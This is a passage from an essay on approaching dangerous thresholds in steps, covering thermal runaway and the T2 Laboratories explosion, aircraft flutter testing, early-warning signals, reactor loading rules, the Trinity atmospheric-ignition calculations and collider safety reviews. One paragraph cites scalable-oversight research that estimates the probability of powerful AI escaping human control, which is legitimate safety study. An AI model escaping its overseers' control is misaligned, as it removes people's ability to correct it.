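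*The Thermal Explosion Revisited*, by Barenblatt, Bell and Crutchfield, gives the cylinder's threshold as a critical radius of √2 times a length that depends only on the material and the temperature of the surroundings. They also calculated the effect of insulating part of the wall. With 256 narrow conducting strips spaced evenly around the wall, the critical radius fell by only 4 per cent, even though the strips made up just 0.2 per cent of the wall. With only a few wide strips, the critical radius depended strongly on how much of the wall conducted heat. Movement inside the vessel also matters, and *On shifting the thermal explosion threshold by a vortical flow* (Guo and Gordon, 2026) analyses the effect of a swirling flow.

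### Using a hot small sample to stand in for a large one

Size and temperature both enter δ, so a material has no single temperature at which it becomes dangerous, and a larger sample ignites in cooler surroundings. *Equation informed time reparametrization for physics informed neural networks* (2026) quotes a critical surrounding temperature of 165.5°C for a single lithium-ion cell and 153°C for a stack of four. Etchells describes an explosion in a factory vessel. Published laboratory tests had indicated that its contents would begin to decompose at 270 to 299°C, but investigators later found that the material would decompose at 153°C at plant scale.

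Testers can therefore heat a small sample to represent a larger, cooler load. RISE, a Swedish research institute, describes the United Nations' N.4 test for self-heating goods, in which a tester puts a 10-centimetre basket of the material in an oven at 140°C. The size of the load that the basket represents depends on the material's activation energy, E. If E is 90 kilojoules per mole, the basket at 140°C is as close to its threshold as a 3-metre cube at 50°C. If E is 70, the matching temperature for the cube is about 30°C, which is an ordinary daytime temperature in the tropics.

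Charcoal that had passed the N.4 test caught fire on two container ships carrying it in bulk from Borneo. The Nautical Institute's *Charcoal fire in container* reports that German investigators concluded the test takes too little account of the cargo's volume. Shippers may no longer use the test to exempt charcoal from the international code for dangerous goods at sea, according to Britannia P&I's *International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Amendment* (2025). The new rules also limit the height or block size of the packages in a container.

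### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made MCMT, a petrol additive. Its two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had never worked with reactive chemical processes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes how they scaled up. In 2000 and 2001 the chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, which sometimes needed heating but never cooling. He reported no extreme release of heat.

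The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. It had about one twenty-first as much wall area per litre as a one-litre vessel of the same shape. Batch 1, in January 2004, gave off unexpected heat, and T2 added cooling to that step of the recipe. Batch 5 had a runaway reaction, and Batch 10 also got hotter than planned. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it could not isolate the cause. After Batch 11, the company told its investors that the plant had started up successfully.

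In July 2005, starting with Batch 42, T2 increased the batch size by a third but kept the same reactor, cooling jacket and vent. The investigators found no record of any new analysis. T2 then ran 133 batches at the larger size without an explosion, but as long as the cooling worked, those batches gave little evidence about what would happen without it.

On 19 December 2007, during Batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes after staff phoned the owners, the reactor burst. The explosion, equivalent to about 1,400 pounds (640 kilograms) of TNT, killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32.

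The plant cooled the reactor by letting city water boil off in a jacket around it. One stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable the system, and the operator had no backup supply ready. T2 ran the cooling components until they failed, and a drain valve had broken down during production at least once since 2006. Investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, although they could not tell which part had failed.

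The reactor's last defence was a rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release pressure. T2 had sized it for the hydrogen that a normal batch gives off, and it was set to burst at 400 psi (28 bar). By the time the pressure got that high, a second, much more violent reaction was under way, and the investigators calculated that a disk of any size with that setting would probably have failed to save the reactor. If the existing disk had been set to burst at 75 psi (5 bar), the solvent would probably have boiled off early enough to carry away the heat.

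### The test that would have shown the danger

The intended reaction, between sodium and an organic compound, ran at about 177°C. Above 199°C, sodium also reacts with the solvent, diglyme, and this second reaction destroyed the plant. None of the chemist's 110 laboratory batches got hotter than 193°C, so they never set it off.

The margin was thin. An organic liquid typically takes about 2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by one degree. With the cooling off and almost no heat escaping, the intended reaction had to release only about 44 kilojoules per kilogram to warm the mixture from 177°C to 199°C, where the solvent began to react. The same heat would warm an equal weight of water by about ten degrees. T2 could not make this comparison because it had no measurements of the heat of the intended reaction or the temperature at which the solvent began to react.

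Both can come from *adiabatic calorimetry*, in which a tester heats a small sample in a cell that loses almost no heat. This reproduces the poor heat loss of a large vessel. In Semenov's terms, it makes w small without a large sample. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had T2's recipe tested this way, using about 50 grams in a 116-millilitre cell, far smaller than the chemist's flask. Once the solvent reaction started, the temperature rose at up to 1,300°C a minute and the cell burst.

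The cell also had to be sealed. When the testers left it open to a larger chamber, solvent evaporated and cooled the mixture, and the pressure peaked below 7 bar. In sealed cells with the same recipe, the pressure passed 100 bar, more than twice the reactor's rated maximum of 600 psi (41 bar). *Kinetic analysis*, fitting reaction rates to such measurements, can extend the results to other conditions. In *Kinetic Analysis of the Runaway Reaction Using Diglyme As a Solvent*, a model with two reactions in sequence fitted the test data well.

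T2 had reasons to order such a test. A 1960 patent suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above the temperature of T2's process. One of the company's design consultants advised a formal hazard study, but investigators found no sign that T2 carried it out. They think the study would probably have led to testing. A common rule for batch reactors is to stay at least 100°C below the temperature where a known runaway begins, according to the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*. T2 routinely ran its reactor at up to about 190°C.

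A test at an intermediate size might not have saved the plant. In 2004 another American company, MFG Chemical, made three batches of a new product in a 30-gallon reactor, then changed the recipe and moved to a 4,000-gallon reactor. Its laboratory tests, designed to raise the yield and cut the cost, had not revealed a decomposition reaction that needed extra cooling. The first large batch reacted out of control and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital.

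## Choosing what to measure and how large a step to take

T2 had 174 batches of experience when its reactor exploded, but nobody had measured how close any of them came to running away. Stepwise testing gives a warning only if each step includes a measurement that changes well before the threshold. Ideally the measured quantity falls steadily to zero at the threshold, as it did in Fermi's countdown. Finding such a quantity usually takes theory. (The choice matters for AI models too, because an ability can seem to appear abruptly on one metric and grow smoothly on another.)

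Aircraft engineers took almost thirty years to find one for *flutter*, a vibration that feeds on the air flowing past it.

### Raising an aircraft's speed in steps

A wing can bend up and down and twist. Twisting changes the angle at which the wing meets the air, which changes the lift and bends the wing. Below a certain speed, called the flutter speed, a vibration loses more energy than it takes from the airflow, so it dies away. Above that speed it grows, often until the structure breaks. Fast aircraft are most at risk, but Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, notes that home-built aircraft have fluttered at 55 miles per hour.

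Early test crews flew a new aircraft to its top speed to see whether it stayed stable. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe introduced a safer method. He shook the aircraft in flight at its natural frequencies, at higher and higher speeds, and plotted the size of the vibration against airspeed. In theory the curve rises to infinity at the flutter speed, so he could estimate that speed from tests below it. German testers used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed, probably because the shaking and recording equipment was inadequate. The method also had a weakness that better equipment would not have fixed, which is that the vibration, like the total number of events in a chain reaction, grows mostly just before the threshold. When American testers tried the method on a Cessna AT-8 in 1941, they avoided destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins".

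Modern testers measure *damping*, the rate at which a vibration dies away, which falls to zero at the flutter speed. The pilot holds a steady speed while a shaker or a moving vane excites the structure. Engineers on the ground calculate the damping, extend its trend to the next speed and decide whether the pilot should fly at that speed. Testing the F-14 fighter took 489 of these runs.

This works if damping falls gradually. In tests of a KC-135 with added winglets, damping fell steadily and the engineers stopped in time. An F-16 with a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks could safely reach zero damping because its vibration stayed limited. A straight line through the earlier measurements roughly predicted the speed at which damping reached zero. But other aircraft go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Kehoe considers the acceleration between test points the most critical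 part of a flight, because the engineers then have only raw traces to watch.

A weak test can also make a dangerous aircraft look safe. In a 1950s programme, a crew shook a tail fin with rudder pulses and no flutter occurred. Small rockets attached to the structure then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. The crew had already flown past the flutter speed, but the rudder pulses had been too weak to set it off.

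### The flutter margin

A simplified wing shows how damping can stay steady as airspeed rises and then suddenly collapse. Suppose that at rest the wing bends at a frequency of 3 hertz and twists at 5 hertz, and that both motions die away at a rate of 1 per second. As dynamic pressure (half the air density times the square of the airspeed) rises, the air couples the two motions more strongly and their frequencies move closer, until they meet at 400 knots. Before they meet, bending and twisting stay in step and the coupling force does no net work over a cycle, so the damping does not change. Once they meet, the motions can fall out of step, which lets the air add energy to the vibration, and the damping disappears within about 5 knots.

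| Airspeed (knots) | Frequencies (hertz) | Lower damping (per second) | Flutter margin (% of value at rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 and 4.9 | 1.0 | 75.7 |
| 300 | 3.4 and 4.7 | 1.0 | 45.2 |
| 350 | 3.6 and 4.6 | 1.0 | 25.4 |
| 400 | 4.1 and 4.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 405 | 4.1 and 4.1 | almost 0 | 0.2 |

The last column is the *flutter margin*, which Norman Zimmerman and Jason Weissenburger proposed in 1964. They took the equations for two coupled vibrations and applied a standard mathematical test of whether the solutions grow or die away. If ω₁ and ω₂ are the two frequencies in radians per second, and β₁ and β₂ are the two damping rates, the margin can be written as

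F = β₁β₂ × [((ω₂² − ω₁²)/(β₁ + β₂))² + 2(ω₁² + ω₂²) + (β₁ + β₂)²]

The bracket is always positive, so F reaches zero exactly when one of the damping rates does. Far below the flutter speed, most of F comes from the gap between the frequencies, which starts to close long before the damping changes. In the simplified wing, F falls linearly with dynamic pressure. A tester who had flown no faster than 350 knots could extend the line through the last two measurements and get the correct flutter speed of 405 knots, even though the damping measurements up to that point showed no sign of flutter.

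Bennett (1982), in *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model*, calculated damping and the flutter margin for a model wing at 0.6 times the speed of sound. The damping curve changed direction and fell to zero between 130 and 155 pounds per square foot of dynamic pressure, while the flutter margin was nearly straight from 80 upwards. But the flutter-margin method requires accurate damping figures for both motions, and one of them often becomes so heavily damped near flutter that testers struggle to measure it. A shortcut that uses only the frequencies overestimated the flutter threshold by 30 per cent in one case.

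NASA ran a harder test by flying an 18-inch wing, attached to an F-15, until it broke up at about 460 knots. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compared what five methods would have predicted as the speed increased. Four of them, including the flutter margin, used only flight data. Below 350 knots, their predictions were scattered or missing, partly because the shakers had barely excited the wing's bending motion. Above 350 knots, they converged on the correct flutter speed.

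The fifth method, the *flutterometer*, starts from a theoretical model of the wing. It widens the model's uncertainty until the model's range of predictions covers the flight measurements, then finds the lowest flutter speed within that range. It gave a reasonable, slightly low estimate almost immediately, but never converged on the true speed. Lind suggests relying on the flutterometer for the early steps and on the flight data near the threshold. The flutter margin therefore gives an earlier warning than damping only when testers can measure it well, which they could not do at low speeds in this flight.

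### A warning that needs little theory

Ecologists rarely have equations as good as those for an aircraft wing. In a 2009 review of tipping points, Scheffer and colleagues proposed that ecologists watch for *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a threshold.

After a small push, a stable system's deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is time and λ is the recovery rate. At many kinds of threshold, λ falls to zero. An observer who cannot push the system can look for two effects of a falling λ in its natural fluctuations. The variance grows in proportion to 1/λ because the system recovers less from each random shock before the next arrives. Successive measurements also become more similar. Their correlation, called *autocorrelation*, is e^(−λΔt) for measurements a time Δt apart. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the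 recovery time rises from one day to ten, the variance rises tenfold, and the correlation between daily measurements rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

The damping of a wing is a recovery rate, so flutter testers were watching for critical slowing down long before ecologists did. In the simplified wing, λ did not change until the last few knots before flutter, which shows the limits of this method.

Slowing down can show that a threshold is near, but locating the threshold takes more theory. In the standard model of a tipping point, called a *fold*, a stable state and an unstable one merge and vanish. Near a fold, λ falls with the square root of the distance to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is at 1, and λ is measured as 2.0 at 0 and 1.6 at 0.36. A straight line through these two rates reaches zero at 1.8, far past the threshold, while a line through their squares reaches zero at 1. *Dynamic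 behavior of elastic strips near shape transition* (2023) proposes this kind of extrapolation for strips that snap from one shape to another, with an exponent that depends on the type of threshold.

Controlled experiments have found the expected warning signs. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012) reported that laboratory yeast populations recovered more slowly as they approached collapse. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) described an experiment that added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored an undisturbed lake next to it for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

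Outside such experiments, the observer has to tell a real warning from a chance rise. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often rising variance correctly distinguishes the two. For each of three records, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, then simulated 500 records from each model.

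| Original record | Crashes caught when 5% of stable records give false alarms | False alarms when the observer catches 90% of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5% | 81% |
| Antarctic ice core | 5.4% | 93% |

For the last two records, rising variance was about as good as guessing, even though the artificial crashes were exactly the type that the theory covers. A method that compared how well the two models fitted each record did better, detecting 61, 34 and 100 per cent of crashes at the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The 100 per cent result, for the ice core, makes the method look better than it is, because the artificial records came from the same models that it was comparing.

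Past collapses are a biased sample for testing early warning signals. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that systems that collapsed by chance, without being pushed towards a threshold, tend to have rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always give the signals without having a critical transition.

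Some collapses also come without warning. A large shock, or an unlucky run of small ones, can knock a system out of its stable state while its recovery rate is still high. If the control parameter moves quickly, there may be too little time for a trend to appear. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined 18 plankton records from nine lakes and classified only four as critical transitions. Most of the indicators did no better than chance, even though lakes are where the signals should, in theory, work best.

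Honey bees gave a similar result. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) simulated a colony and found that the signals needed about 1,600 days of data to become reliable. They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives, five of them heavily infested with mites, and scored how well each measure told the doomed colonies from the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. Average hive temperature, which needs no theory of tipping points, scored 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to settle the exact scores, but a beekeeper could not have acted on any of these measures with confidence.

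An observer who sees no slowing down therefore has poor grounds for taking another step. Slowing down is a more useful sign when a tester can push the system deliberately, repeat the push and compare the response with an untouched control.

### How far to go next

The next increase must be small enough to keep the operating point below the low end of the estimated range for the threshold, with a margin for overshooting. It must also wait until the effects of the previous increase have had time to appear.

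Suppose the engineers can measure the simplified wing's flutter margin to within 2 percentage points. A line through measurements at 300 and 350 knots could then reach zero anywhere from 393 to 423 knots. If the pilot might overshoot by 5 knots, the next test point must be below 388. They choose 380. The measurement there, together with the one at 300, narrows the range to between 399 and 413, so the following point must be below 394. The steps shrink from 50 knots to 30 and then to less than 14.

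The average of several predictions is not a safe target speed. At 0.8 times the speed of sound, Lind's five methods gave flutter speeds from 852 to 886 feet per second, with an average of 875. The wing's true flutter speed was 871, so a pilot who flew up to the average would have destroyed the wing.

Testers can also stop early if they do not need the extra speed. Tech Briefs describes a 15 per cent margin below the speed at which damping trends suggest flutter. Applying that margin to the pessimistic estimate of 393 knots gives a limit of 334 knots, so if the aircraft needs only 330 knots, testers could stop testing at 350 knots.

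Reactor crews follow a simpler rule when they load fuel. They use the inverse-multiplication plot to predict how much more fuel the core needs to go critical, then add a fraction of that amount, commonly no more than half, before measuring again. If a core needs 80 more kilograms, they add at most 40, then 20, then 10. Adding half keeps the core below critical as long as the predicted remainder is less than twice the true one.

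The same rule works for control rods. The table below applies it to the Department of Energy's rod-withdrawal exercise, where the reactor goes critical at about 13 inches of withdrawal. Each forecast comes from a straight line through the inverses of the latest two counts.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Forecast critical position (inches) | Largest next step under the half rule (inches) |
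|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 86 | 13.1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 120 | 13.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 192 | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 500 | 13.2 | 0.6 |

The first forecast dangerously overestimates the distance to criticality, because the first two inches of withdrawal had little effect on the count. Even so, an operator who took the largest step the rule allows would stop at 12 inches, just short of criticality. A step of 60 per cent of the predicted distance would have gone past it. The rule also forbids the exercise's last step, from 10 to 12 inches, which happened to be safe but covered more than half of the remaining distance.

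Even the half rule fails if the operator reads the counter too early. Suppose a step raises k from 0.90 to 0.99 in a core with a steady neutron source. The neutron population should climb from 10 to 100 times the number the source supplies per generation, but after 30 generations it has reached only 33 times. An operator who took this as the final value would calculate k as 0.97 and the remaining margin as 0.03, three times its real size. Adding half that false margin would bring k to about 1.005. After 300 generations the population would be 96 times the source's supply, and the error would be negligible.

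The system slows down as it nears the threshold, so a fixed test period that is long enough for the early steps can be much too short for the last ones. It can also end before a slow runaway becomes visible, as a one-day test of the wide cylinder of powder would have done.

### Steps larger than the remaining margin

Two physicists at Los Alamos died after bringing the same 6.2-kilogram plutonium core close to criticality by hand. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around the core to reflect escaping neutrons back into it. His counters indicated that one more brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he pulled the brick away, he dropped it onto the middle of the stack. He knocked it off at once, but died 25 days later.

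On 21 May 1946, with seven other people in the room, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the core, using a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped, the shell dropped into place, and Slotin died nine days later.

Daghlian had measured correctly and drawn the right conclusion. His mistake was to hold a brick that would add more than the remaining margin directly over the assembly, where he could drop it. A step-size rule therefore has to cover the largest change an accident could cause as well as the change the tester intends. This was more urgent with plutonium because the band above k = 1 in which it can be controlled is narrow. Both assemblies went past prompt criticality, and the burst of radiation was over before anyone could react. The cadmium strips at Chicago had guarded against this kind of slip.

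After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos ended hand assembly and had operators bring the parts together by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

### When small steps teach too little

Cautious steps can use up time and hardware without testing what matters. Wernher von Braun's engineers planned to flight-test the Saturn V, the rocket for the Moon landings, one stage at a time. The first flights would have carried dummy upper stages, as those of the smaller Saturn I did. In late 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered "all-up" testing instead, which meant that the first Saturn V to fly would have three working stages and carry an Apollo spacecraft.

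Each test flight used up an enormous rocket. Von Braun later recalled being persuaded by another argument as well, that a successful flight with dummy stages would have been weak evidence about the full rocket. Liquid hydrogen is so light that it needs huge tanks, while dummy stages filled with water could have been far smaller. The test rocket would have been much shorter than the real one, with a different aerodynamic shape and different vibrations.

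The first all-up flight, on 9 November 1967, succeeded. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook heavily along its length, lost two of its five second-stage engines and could not restart its third stage. Engineers traced one of the engine failures to a small fuel line that broke because nothing damped its vibration in the vacuum of space. The ground tests, supposedly the safer step, did not reveal this fault because air condensing on the cold line damped the vibration. NASA fixed the problems and put a crew on the third Saturn V, which flew around the Moon in December 1968.

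NASA had already fired each stage on the ground, and nobody was aboard the first two flights, so a failure would have meant losing a rocket and some months of work. Fermi's team had more reason to take small steps. Adding a layer of graphite took less than a day, they learned about the finished pile from every partial one, and a runaway reaction would have happened in the middle of Chicago.

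## Deciding by calculation when the test could be the catastrophe

NASA could build another Saturn V if it lost one in a test, but physicists had to consider whether testing the first atomic bomb, and later running two particle colliders, might kill everyone. They therefore had to settle the question by calculation before they went ahead.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. According to *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Teller raised the fear that the same heat might start fusion in the air. If fusing nitrogen heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

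The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. They compared the energy that hot air gains from fusion with the energy it loses as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", so the threshold for ignition is a safety factor of 1.

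When they were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, which gives each nucleus a target area of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. They assumed that every fusion would release 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy for single particles), the figure for the most energetic reaction they thought common enough to matter.

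Suppose the air is at a little over 100 billion degrees, which physicists call a temperature of 10 MeV. A cubic centimetre of air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei, and at that temperature they approach each other at about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second. Each nucleus then has

4 × 10¹⁹ × 2 × 10⁻²⁴ × 1.9 × 10⁹ ≈ 150,000

collisions per second. Two nuclei share the 17.7 MeV from each collision, so the gain is about 1.3 MeV per nucleus every millionth of a second.

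The hot nuclei also lose energy to the electrons around them. An electron emits radiation when a nucleus deflects it, and this energy escapes because air is so transparent to the radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated how hot the electrons would be when they radiated energy as fast as they received it, then used that temperature to find the rate of loss. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest safety factor was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV, where each nucleus would lose roughly 2.1 MeV for every 1.3 MeV it gained.

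The safety factor of 1.6 applies at a temperature of 10 MeV, and no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The helium nuclei from the fusion reactions travel about 57 metres through air, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose much of its energy through its surface. To heat a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV, more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium would have to fission completely, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1 per cent of the energy would go into the air. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy in collisions with the radiation, which widens the margin further.

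The assumption about nitrogen was pessimistic too. Measurements in the 1970s suggest that its target area for fusion is probably less than half the value in the report, which would at least double the smallest safety factor. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, found that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real one could sustain a nuclear detonation, but only if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

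"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) expresses less confidence that its analysis covers every possibility. It allows for a distant chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself in the atmosphere, and it calls for further work because its argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. A safety factor covers errors in the quantities used to calculate it, but not processes the calculation leaves out.

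### What the physicists knew before Trinity

The decision to test cannot have been based on LA-602, which was finished thirteen months after the Trinity explosion of 16 July 1945. The earlier work is harder to reconstruct. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described it in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In Bethe's account, J. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough in 1942 to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". Konopinski then did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos, and Bethe said the answer was absolutely clear before the test.

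Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check which margins they had calculated by then. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists' conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing for a hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make its risk look small by comparison. Still, his remark fits the sequence of events, since the physicists had a sound mechanism and a large margin in 1945 and improved the evidence for both afterwards.

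### Compton's "three in a million"

In a popular version of the story, the physicists calculated a small but real chance of destroying the world and then went ahead. This version comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck for *American Weekly*. As Kent (2003) summarises it in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

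Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced either number. LA-602 contains no probability, and its energy balance cannot supply one, because a ratio of 1.6 between losses and gains does not measure how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also believed Compton had never seen the calculations.

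Kent points out that Compton apparently never corrected the interview, though it made him seem to have gambled with everyone's lives. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, and that three in a million was roughly the risk he considered acceptable in wartime. The figure is therefore better evidence of what Compton would tolerate than of the danger. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

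It has since given its name to the "Compton constant", which Engels, Baek, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues (2025) define in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. They quote Compton's own figure as 3 in 100,000. They propose estimating the constant from contests in which weaker AI models supervise stronger ones, and argue that there may be only one chance to control the first superhuman systems.

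### Collisions that nature has already made

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes particles together at close to the speed of light. Members of the public worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that a physicist who tried to calm them seems to have set off a second scare, about *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A strangelet of the wrong kind might turn every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth.

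Brookhaven asked a group of physicists to review the dangers. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, begins with theoretical arguments. A black hole forms when the dimensionless number 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where M is the mass packed into a radius R, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Even with assumptions chosen to make this number as large as possible, it would reach only about 10⁻²² at RHIC. Strangelets were harder to rule out because the theory of strange matter is less exact. For a disaster, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, even tiny lumps would have to last long enough to do harm, the lumps would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The reviewers considered each of these unlikely.

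They added an argument that the bomb physicists had not had. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, astronomers should see the results. One fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, which would then spread at the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei had happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. As none of them caused this, the chance per collision is probably no more than about 1 in 10⁴⁷. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the total risk is at most about

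2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

RHIC would actually use gold, which is rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and for gold the limit is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

This reasoning doesn't depend on a theory of how empty space might decay, but it does assume that the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters. For strangelets, the match is imperfect. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies off at high speed, and a strangelet would probably break up before it settled. In a collider, two beams collide head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them, so the rate at which astronomers see stars explode limits how often this can happen. But a strangelet that lived just long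 enough to hit something in a laboratory could decay before it reached a star, and the limit would not apply to it.

Jaffe and colleagues accepted that both limits could fail under special assumptions. They replied that the failure of a limit would not make dangerous strangelets more likely, and that they relied mainly on the theory anyway.

Kent objected to how the physicists had interpreted their own numbers. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had put the risk below 2 in 100 million for ten years of operation and concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, which at 2 in 100 million each adds up to 1, so the limit allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, even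 the limit of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths. These are upper limits, and the real risk could be far smaller or zero. But Kent estimated that the standards governments already apply to radiation would require a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, collides protons at much higher energies. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with energies equivalent to an LHC collision or higher have struck the Earth. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.

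The difference in speed mattered here too, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one from the LHC could stay. Ellis and colleagues first noted that theory predicts tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, although nobody has directly observed this. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays. If they somehow lost their charge, very dense stars such as white dwarfs would still have stopped them. In the versions of the theory where a black hole could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

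### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Every number in these reviews depends on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a formula that takes this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure a safety review gives. P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument has a serious flaw. The formula weights the first by the chance that the argument is sound and the second by the chance that it is flawed.

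Suppose a review puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the review's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 in a billion to the reader's estimate. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the review's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

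With the same doubts about the argument, other estimates give these results.

| Review's estimate | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.000001 in a million |

Once the estimated probability of catastrophe is below about one in a million, lowering it further makes almost no difference to the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a small number depends on the physics being right and gives readers no more reason to believe that it is. If Compton's three in a million was ever an estimate of danger, it must have been a guess at the risk from the physics being wrong.

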